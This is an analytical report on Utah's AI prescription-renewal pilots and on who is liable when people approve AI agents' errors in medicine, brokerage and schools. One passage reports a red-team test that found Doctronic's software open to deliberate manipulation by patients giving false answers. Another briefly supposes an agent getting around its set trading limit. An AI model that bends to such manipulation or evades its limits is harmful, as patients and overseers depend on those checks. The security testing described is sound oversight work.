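Suppose the software alone would seriously harm 4% of patients, but physicians stop 90% of the harmful renewals. The rate of serious harm in phase one is then 0.4%, and there is about a 37% chance that none of the 250 patients is seriously harmed. If the state treated this clean record as proof of safety and moved to phase two, the software could seriously harm about 40 of the next 1,000 patients, unless reviewers caught the mistakes before the patients took the medicine.

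In this example, the physicians would have stopped about nine dangerous renewals in phase one, so the state should pay more attention to the renewals that physicians rejected than to the absence of injuries. But a rejection shows only that a physician thought the renewal was unsafe, since nobody finds out what would have happened to the patient. And if a physician wrongly approves a dangerous renewal, it counts as agreement.

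Doctronic has rated the disagreements using a published scale of medical risk. About three months into the pilot, every reported case fell between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. The ratings are more informative than the lack of incident reports, but they cover only problems the reviewing physicians noticed.

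In a stronger test, other physicians would decide on the renewals using the patients' full medical records, without seeing the software's recommendation. The state could then compare their decisions with what the software would have done alone.

### Renewing without the full medical record

A physician working from incomplete information can wrongly approve the same prescription renewal as the software. Surescripts can show which medicines a patient has collected, but it may not show recent laboratory results, a new diagnosis of kidney disease or a note that a specialist has stopped a drug.

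In a May 6 memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain this information. A strict rule would have allowed a renewal only if the company could retrieve the patient's record or the patient accepted a free video visit. The office instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to do one or the other, and record why any decline.

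The office mainly argues that a strict rule would hold Doctronic to a higher standard than many existing services. Utah's pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill of some medicines without a prescriber's authorisation, and telehealth companies often renew prescriptions without the patient's earlier records. A strict rule could also exclude some of the people the pilot might help most. The memo cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

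These are good reasons not to exclude such patients, but the memo acknowledges that the comparison has limits. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency physician can examine them. Changes in a patient's record also matter most in long-term treatment, the kind Doctronic renews. Joshua Sharfstein's warning about making such agents broadly available applies here too.

The memo also relies on physicians reviewing every renewal, but they do so only in phase one, and even then they may not have the missing record. The free video visit would matter more as the state reduced physician review, so it would make sense to require it for the riskier drugs before phase two.

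The office did propose stricter rules for some drugs, after members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards had raised concerns:

- Flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, should come off the list.
- Before each renewal of the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the software should ask about bleeding, new interacting medicines and recent or planned procedures. Any positive answer should go to a physician.
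- Patients on these three drugs should start with a 30-day supply, see a physician at about 90 days and twice a year thereafter, and have current laboratory results on file.
- The software should not renew short courses of steroids in which the dose gradually falls.
- Patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic, should have a blood test on file within 30 days of the first renewal and see a physician at 90 days.

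According to the same memo, the drug list excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the memo's proposals for blood thinners and chlorthalidone cast doubt on this. Clinical experts reviewed the list before launch and removed several drugs, but they left flecainide on it. The later slides to the medical board report that the state has removed one drug and clarified the process for others.

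### The medical board's request to suspend the pilot

On April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The signers objected that the state had told the board about the agreement only after the software was in use. They also argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because the physician has to consider side effects, interactions and whether the medicine still works. Without that reassessment, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for years.

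The state refused the next day. It pointed out that medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, that the software must ask about the matters the board had listed, and that a physician was approving every renewal. The state also receives monthly reports and can change or cancel the pilot.

The reply is convincing about the immediate danger, since patients in phase one had at least as much physician review as the state's plan promised. It is less convincing about the board's broader objection. The pilot is meant to remove physician approval later, so physicians' approval of renewals now cannot show that removing it will be safe. The board also wanted a say in that decision, but the reply described the board's role as advisory.

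The two sides have since formed a joint working group, according to Fierce Healthcare. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

### The outside security test

An outside team also tried to misuse Doctronic's software, a test known as red teaming, and found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate manipulation. The AI office concluded that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely, and that hard blocks prevented the software from dispensing controlled substances without authorisation.

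That conclusion is reasonable for honest patients, but some people will have a reason to lie. Someone might give false answers to get a blood thinner without the required blood test, or to get medicine for a relative. In phase one, a physician could notice strange answers, but in later phases the pharmacist may be the only person who could stop the renewal. Before phase two, the company should fix any weakness that physicians currently compensate for and repeat the test.

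### The pilots in late 2026

Doctronic's pilot moved more slowly than the company expected. In July the company hoped to switch to fully automated renewals soon, according to ABC News, but seven months after the launch the pilot was still in phase one. Meanwhile, the state approved pilots with other companies, including some that go beyond renewals.

| Pilot | What the software does | First stage | Second stage | Later checks |
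|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legion | Renews some psychiatric medicines | Physician approves the first 250 requests | Physicians review the next 1,000 afterwards | Monthly random sample |
| Nolla | Issues first prescriptions and refills for acne creams and other topical treatments | Physician approves prescriptions for 100 patients | Physician reviews prescriptions daily for 500 patients | Weekly sample |

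Legion's software may not renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines, and must refer patients who are pregnant or show signs of suicidal thoughts or mania. Unlike Doctronic, Legion must meet set targets for how often physicians agree with its software. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, they must agree on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

Neither of Doctronic's figures, 91% and 97%, would meet the first of these standards, although the two companies may count agreement differently. If two physicians agree only about 91% of the time, a careful physician might fail Legion's test too. A score is useful only if the state also defines who reviews the case, what information they have and what happens when reviewers disagree.

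Chance also affects the result. To agree on more than 98% of 250 requests, software can disagree on at most four. Software with a true agreement rate of 97% would still pass about 13% of the time, and software with a true rate of 99% would fail about 11% of the time. The test can therefore find bad systems, but it is too small to separate good ones from slightly worse ones.

Nolla's pilot gives software more authority, because no clinician has already prescribed the medicine. Its first stage is also smaller, and 100 cases without serious harm would put an upper bound of 3% on the rate of serious harm. The lower risk of the treatments partly justifies these differences. The software covers only adults without severe acne, offers no oral medicines and chooses from treatments the company has approved in advance. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the software's recommendations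 in earlier cases.

Utah has also approved August AI, which will renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness, which will design pelvic floor therapy for women. Neither had started by October 8, according to ASCO AI in Oncology. The three new pilots could eventually run without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). Two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on to the experiment (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). The state has asked its medical board to help assess about 40 more proposals.

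### When to grant authority and when to withdraw it

Utah's pilots widen an agent's authority mainly after a set number of cases, while the American Medical Association's October 2026 framework starts from the quality of the evidence. According to Vaidya, its principle is that agents performing clinical functions must be supported by evidence and keep performing well.

Doctronic's agreement addresses the framework's question about permitted tasks well, with a list of drugs and a ban on changing treatment. It is weaker on the situations in which the software may act, since a drug that is safe for most patients can be dangerous for someone whose kidney disease is missing from the prescription record. The association's principle also requires an agent to keep performing well after passing phase one in order to keep its authority.

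Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania would go further and license AI systems against common standards, much as states license physicians. Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced similar bills. Utah is considering a version in which the FDA would evaluate a system's training, the state would monitor it through a "digital residency", and the licensing division could then take action against it. The state is also considering clinical trials, permanent collaboration with physicians, and monitoring throughout a system's life.

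| Approach | Test for more authority | Ground for withdrawing it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic's agreement | "Consistent safety", with no set score | The state may end the agreement at any time and for any reason |
| Legion's pilot | More than 98%, then more than 99%, agreement with physicians | The state may act on monthly reports and complaints |
| AMA framework | Evidence for the tasks and situations | Failure to maintain high-quality performance |
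| Licensing | Common standards and a supervised period | Enforcement by the licensing authority |

A licence would make it easier to compare products, but software can change much faster than a physician does. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford warns of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny the original received. A licence for one version would be a poor guide to the next, especially if the company had tuned the new version to refer fewer patients.

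Utah has broad power to end its agreement with Doctronic, but the agreement does not specify which results should lead the state to do so. The state could set conditions for returning to physician approval of every renewal, such as a confirmed serious injury, a new class of drugs, a major software update or physicians agreeing with the AI less often than a set rate. It could apply these conditions to only the affected drugs, so that a problem with blood thinners would not stop patients from renewing asthma inhalers.

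## Who answers when an approved action causes harm

If a patient is harmed because an AI summary left out a medicine, the physician's signature shows who accepted the summary. It doesn't determine who pays the patient, whether the physician is disciplined, whether a regulator fines anyone, or whether the hospital breached its own duty. Different bodies decide these matters by different tests, so one mistake can lead to all four consequences or none.

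| Consequence | Who decides | Main question | What the signature adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Court, arbitrator or the parties in a settlement | Did carelessness or a defective product cause the harm? | Evidence that the reviewer accepted the output |
| Professional discipline | Licensing body | Did this person fall below the profession's standards? | The name of the professional |
| Penalty on a firm | Regulator | Did the firm have the controls that the rules require? | Little, if the controls were weak |
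| The deployer's own duty | Court, regulator or employer | Did the hospital, firm or school provide safe systems and enough supervision? | Little, if staff had no time to review |

### Three failures and who could have prevented them

Suppose an AI summary leaves out the timolol drops that the patient with asthma uses. Her physician increases her asthma medicine but doesn't stop the drops, and she has a severe attack. At a brokerage, an agent sells a customer's shares for little more than half their value because someone set the price limit at 50% below the last trade instead of 5%. At a school, an AI-generated worksheet about a solar eclipse states that ordinary sunglasses are enough protection for looking at the Sun. The teacher hands it out, and a pupil damages an eye.

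| Party | Summary | Share sale | Worksheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Test for omissions, including from scanned letters | Test how the agent sells when there are few buyers | Screen for well-known physical dangers |
| Deployer | Give physicians time to open the record | Test the limits with deliberately bad orders | Require a science teacher to check practical activities |
| Reviewer | Read recent letters from other clinics | Nobody reviewed this order | Recognise the danger |
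| Person who set the scope | Require the summary to list documents it could not read | Set the limit at 5% | Exclude practical activities |

The physician and the teacher had the last chance to prevent harm, but the person who set the agent's scope could have prevented all three failures before it started work. That person's employer is usually legally responsible for the decision.

### Malpractice and the hospital's liability

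To win a malpractice case in the United States, a patient generally has to show that the physician fell below the standard of a reasonably careful colleague and that this caused the injury. Relying on a summary isn't automatically careless, so a court would probably ask whether a careful physician would have opened the eye clinic's letter when an asthmatic patient's breathing suddenly got worse.

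A hospital usually has to pay for the negligence of physicians it employs, even if it did nothing wrong itself. Many American physicians are independent contractors, which can complicate such claims. But courts in many states recognise that a hospital has its own duty to provide safe equipment and sound policies. A hospital might breach that duty if it expected physicians to check 40 AI summaries a day without giving them time to open the records. In England, a patient would normally claim against the NHS trust that runs the hospital.

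Claims against the supplier are less predictable. In a New Jersey case, a weight-loss program appears to have recommended a two-drug combination to a physician, who prescribed it. The law firm Holland & Knight (2018) expected courts to hold that the physician could not delegate the duty to exercise medical judgement. It was unclear how a patient could prove that the program caused the harm when a physician had to write the prescription.

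American courts have reached different results in other software cases:

- Alicia Sampson sued over the death of her husband Joshua after a heart screening, as Justice Mendheim, in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, recounts. The software labelled test results "normal" or "abnormal". A company witness testified that "no independent medical doctor reviews and evaluates this data" before the clinic received the report, according to FindLaw's copy of the opinion. The developer avoided liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors, according to Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *Docs' AI angst*.
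- A physician used an "approve all" button without scrolling to one of the orders, and the patient did not get continuous monitoring and suffered a permanent disability. The patient settled with the hospital and sued the developer of the record software. A trial court ruled for the developer, but a federal appeals court reversed the decision, according to Hogan Lovells' *LS&HC Horizons 2023* (2023).
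- In a case about an alleged antibiotic overdose, a court dismissed the claim against a health software company. It held that the company had no duty to build in dosing safeguards merely because it could have done so, as the American Pharmacists Association's *Court rejects liability of health information technology firm for alleged antibiotic overdose* reports.

None of these cases involved an AI agent, and no appellate court appears to have decided who is liable when a physician approves an agent's error. The "approve all" case comes closest to a careless sign-off. It suggests that a physician's click doesn't always end a claim about how the developer designed the screen.

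Physicians who reject AI advice could also be more likely to lose a malpractice suit, according to research reported by Bettelheim (2026) in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*. That would give them a reason to accept doubtful output, which defeats the purpose of having them review it.

A licensing body can discipline a physician even if no patient sues, as the Texas penalties for failing to review AI records show. It can also decline to act after a patient wins compensation, because one understandable mistake may not be professional misconduct.

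### Liability in Utah's prescription pilot

Utah's agreement with Doctronic treats compensation and discipline separately. The state promises not to discipline physicians merely for being named as prescribers, but only if they have no direct contact with the patient or another health professional. A physician who carelessly approves a renewal in the first phase has done more than be named as the prescriber, so the promise may not cover that mistake. The agreement makes Doctronic fully responsible for monitoring its system and requires the company to protect the state's offices from claims arising from its work, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

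Injured patients keep their legal remedies, but Doctronic's terms may make them hard to use. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes a JAMA Internal Medicine article which found that the terms cap damages, require individual arbitration and deny that the service creates a physician–patient relationship. The cap could matter a great deal to someone who has a stroke after a wrong renewal. A court might refuse to enforce some of these terms, but the patient would first have to pay a lawyer to challenge them.

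Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, so there should be money to pay at least some claims. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* suggests that this coverage of AI decisions may influence how courts and regulators assign responsibility elsewhere.

Patients could also have trouble getting evidence of why the software approved a drug. Doctronic promises to log every decision point, but the agreement exempts its software from the usual telehealth duty to keep medical records and make them available to each patient. Patients may therefore depend on the company to produce the log.

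### Brokers' supervision and Britain's senior managers

Nobody approved the share sale individually, so the customer's claim would be about how the brokerage set and tested its limits. American brokerage contracts usually send such disputes to arbitration, which produces little precedent. A broker's breach of a FINRA rule doesn't generally entitle the customer to damages by itself, though it can help show that the broker was careless.

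FINRA's Rule 3110 requires each brokerage to have a supervisory system, written procedures and registered supervisors for its lines of business. The SEC can also penalise a firm or supervisor for failing to reasonably supervise another person who breaks securities law. Courts have not settled how this duty applies when the decision is made by an AI agent, which isn't a person. The firm still can't blame the agent, because FINRA's rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. In the Knight Capital and Citigroup cases, regulators penalised the firms for weak controls, regardless of what individual employees had done.

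The United Kingdom makes it easier to trace a failure to an individual. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, financial firms must document what each senior manager is responsible for. If a firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can act against the manager responsible if it proves the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. People who approve the deployment of trading algorithms usually hold a certified role, so the firm must check every year that they are fit for it. In 2025, the Treasury proposed moving the certification rules out of legislation so that regulators could simplify them.

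In 2023 the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB Bank, £81,620 over the bank's failed move to a new computer system in 2018. Abarca had not made sure that TSB got enough assurance that its supplier was ready. The case involved ordinary software, but a senior manager who accepts an AI supplier's test results without asking how they apply to the firm's own trading could be held responsible in a similar way.

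### A school's duty of care

Schools in England must take reasonable care of their pupils, and if a teacher's negligence injures a pupil, the teacher's employer normally pays compensation. The danger of looking at the Sun is well known, so the pupil with the damaged eye would probably have a good claim whether the teacher wrote the worksheet or only approved it.

Buying the tool from an outside company may not transfer the school's duty. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), which concerned a swimming lesson, the UK Supreme Court held that a school can be liable for the negligence of a contractor it has entrusted with part of its own duty to pupils. Courts have not decided whether this reasoning extends to an AI supplier. An AI tutor that teaches pupils by itself seems closer to a swimming instructor than a worksheet tool that a teacher controls.

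A worksheet that teaches a wrong method for adding fractions is very unlikely to lead to compensation. American courts have generally refused claims for poor teaching since *Peter W. v. San Francisco Unified School District* (1976), in which a high school graduate who could barely read sued the district. English law is somewhat more open to such claims. In *Phelps v Hillingdon* (2000), the House of Lords allowed one over an educational psychologist's failure to recognise a pupil's dyslexia. But one bad worksheet, which a teacher can correct the following week, is far less serious. The school should still correct the mistake and tell any other teachers who use the worksheet.

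In the United States, a federal law from 2001 also limits teachers' personal liability for ordinary negligence at work, subject to conditions, and many school districts have partial immunity. The pupil in the eclipse example could therefore have a weaker claim in some American states than in England.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU is making it easier for injured people to claim against suppliers. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, and explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the supplier was careless.

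Under the directive, a third party's mistake doesn't reduce what a supplier owes an injured person. If a defective summarising tool and an inattentive physician both contributed to the asthma attack, the patient could claim the full amount from the supplier, which might then seek a share from the hospital under national law. The physician's signature therefore protects the supplier much less than it might in an American case.

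Courts can order a supplier to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the supplier refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. This could help a patient who cannot examine the language model involved.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so it could help the patient and the pupil but not the investor. In the worksheet case, the pupil would have to argue that the tool was defective, not just that the text was wrong, because the directive does not treat information as a product.

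It is also unclear when an omission makes a summarising tool defective, because every summary leaves something out. A tool is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. European courts have yet to apply the new rules to AI agents. Claims against a careless physician or hospital still depend on national law, since the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

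### What an approval record must contain

Anyone investigating the patient's asthma attack needs to know whether the software never retrieved the eye clinic's letter or retrieved it and left out the drops. A signature can't show which happened. The table lists what a useful record would contain and compares it with two sets of existing expectations in American finance. The first is FINRA's suggested logs for generative AI, as described in Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The second is the SEC's rule on the record a broker must keep of each customer order.

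| Item | Example for the summary | FINRA's suggested logs | SEC order record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version 4.2, installed on May 3 | Yes | No |
| Inputs | 31 documents, and one scanned letter the software could not read | Prompts | Customer's instructions |
| Output shown | The exact draft on the physician's screen | Yes | Terms of the order |
| Scope in force | Notes from the past two years, under version 6 of the hospital's rules | Not listed | Only whether the broker used its own discretion |
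| Reviewer | The physician's name and role | Human review, but no specific field | Person who entered or accepted the order |
| Time | Opened at 9:52, signed at 9:53 | When the firm used each model version | Receipt, entry and, where feasible, execution |
| Edits | Physician deleted a wrong dose | Not listed | Changes and cancellations |
| Reason | "Dose confirmed with patient" | The agent's decisions, but not the reviewer's reasons | No |

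A brokerage that uses an agent needs both FINRA's suggestions, which are better for finding out what the model did, and the SEC's rule, which is better for finding out who handled an order and when. FINRA also suggests tracking an agent's actions, which would help reconstruct a series of trades. In the EU, reports of completed trades already identify the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision.

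For the share sale, the most important entry would be the 50% limit and who set it, when and why. Firms can easily lose track of such rules if employees write them into an agent's instructions. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) calls the resulting burden "rule debt", because the firm must eventually find, test and reconcile rules that have no owner or version history.

Physicians who had to type a reason for every approval would soon paste in the same sentence each time. It would be more sensible to ask for a reason only when they dismiss a warning or make a substantial change, and to let the software record everything else. The deployer also has to protect these logs, which may contain as much sensitive information as the patient's chart.

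The record should last at least as long as someone can bring a claim. American brokers must keep order records for three years. In England, an injured child can generally sue until the age of 21, so a school might need the record of the eclipse worksheet for more than a decade. Keeping records that long would be excessive for fractions worksheets but reasonable for activities that could injure someone.

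Records can also be used against the people who create them. Shryock (2026), in *Your AI scribe is saving you time*, warns physicians that every AI-written note carries their signature and that lawyers, auditors and patients are starting to read these notes closely. A log of a one-minute review looks bad for the physician, but if it also shows that the hospital had assigned 40 summaries that morning, the hospital looks worse. The record should therefore include workload.

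### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people who work with an automated system can take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. She compares them to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver, because they absorb the blame and protect the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

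An Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was partly to blame because she had been looking away from the road. But federal investigators also criticised Uber's weak oversight of its drivers, and Uber had designed a job in which someone had to watch a mostly reliable car for hours.

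Physicians who approve AI output can be in a similar position. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* describes a JAMA Health Forum brief that warns of a "no-win" situation, in which physicians must rely on opaque tools but remain fully accountable for the results. Brady (2026), in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*, warns that AI scribes' mistakes could lead to lawsuits. In the simulation with AI-drafted patient messages, most physicians missed each planted error, so blaming one physician for missing such an error would punish someone for performing about as well as their colleagues.

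When a named person approves an action, victims and regulators have someone to question. According to the article in JAMA Internal Medicine, responsibility for an automated prescription renewal in Utah could pass between the developer, a physician who reviewed earlier requests, the state, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms. Each could plausibly blame another. When a physician renews a prescription, the patient at least knows whose decision to challenge.

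Baum and colleagues argue that whoever sets an agent's limits owes an explanation when the agent causes harm, regardless of fault, because that person had a chance to take precautions. This is a good reason to name someone, but not to make that person pay for all the harm, since the duty to explain is moral and doesn't determine who owes damages.

They also distinguish four kinds of failure, which the share sale can illustrate. If a manager chose the 50% limit, the failure was in specification. If the manager chose 5% and an engineer entered 50%, the failure was in translation. If the limit was correct but the agent got around it, the failure was in compliance. If earlier sales had shown that the limit was too loose and nobody acted, the failure was in inspection. Asking only who approved the agent would miss most of these differences.

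The reviewer should answer for what a careful person could have noticed with the time and information available. The person who set the agent's scope should explain its limits, and the deployer should explain the reviewer's workload. Britain's senior manager rules come fairly close to this, because they name someone in advance but punish that person only for failing to take reasonable steps. They would still be unfair to a manager who had the title without the authority to stop a deployment.

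### Proposals to share accountability

The American Medical Association wants physicians, developers and healthcare organisations to have distinct responsibilities. It argues that physicians shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when much of the AI's development and deployment is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). Its framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). These clauses can require a customer to cover a vendor's legal losses.

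In November 2026 the association went further and called for laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products injure patients despite being used as intended. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance, and hospitals that required physicians to use a harmful product could be responsible for its errors, according to Bettelheim and Owens.

The association represents physicians, so it has an interest in shielding them from liability. Its proposal makes sense for errors that a physician could not reasonably detect. The insurance requirement is essential because without it, the shield would leave some patients with nobody able to compensate them. But the shield depends on physicians using the product "as intended." If a supplier's instructions tell them to verify every statement against the full record, almost none will do so, and the shield will rarely apply.

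In *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems*, Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2025) argue that the parties should be jointly accountable, partly to avoid scapegoating. They argue that developers, clinicians and authorities depend on each other's information. Explanations of the AI's output can help them share that information, but can't solve the accountability problem alone. For the missing eye drops, the supplier would explain how its software selects documents, the hospital would explain which letters it could retrieve, and the physician would explain what the review had covered.

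Joint accountability could easily become an excuse for nobody to answer for harm. Hospitals can reduce this risk by choosing the executive accountable for a tool before they adopt it. *To implement health AI, first decide who's accountable* (Justice, 2025) describes this as the first step in AI governance. For compensation, the law already has a useful rule called joint and several liability, which lets an injured person recover the full amount from any one of the parties liable for the same harm. The parties then divide the cost among themselves. The EU's directive applies this rule when several suppliers are liable, so a patient would not have to work out whether the language model or the software built around it contributed more to the error.
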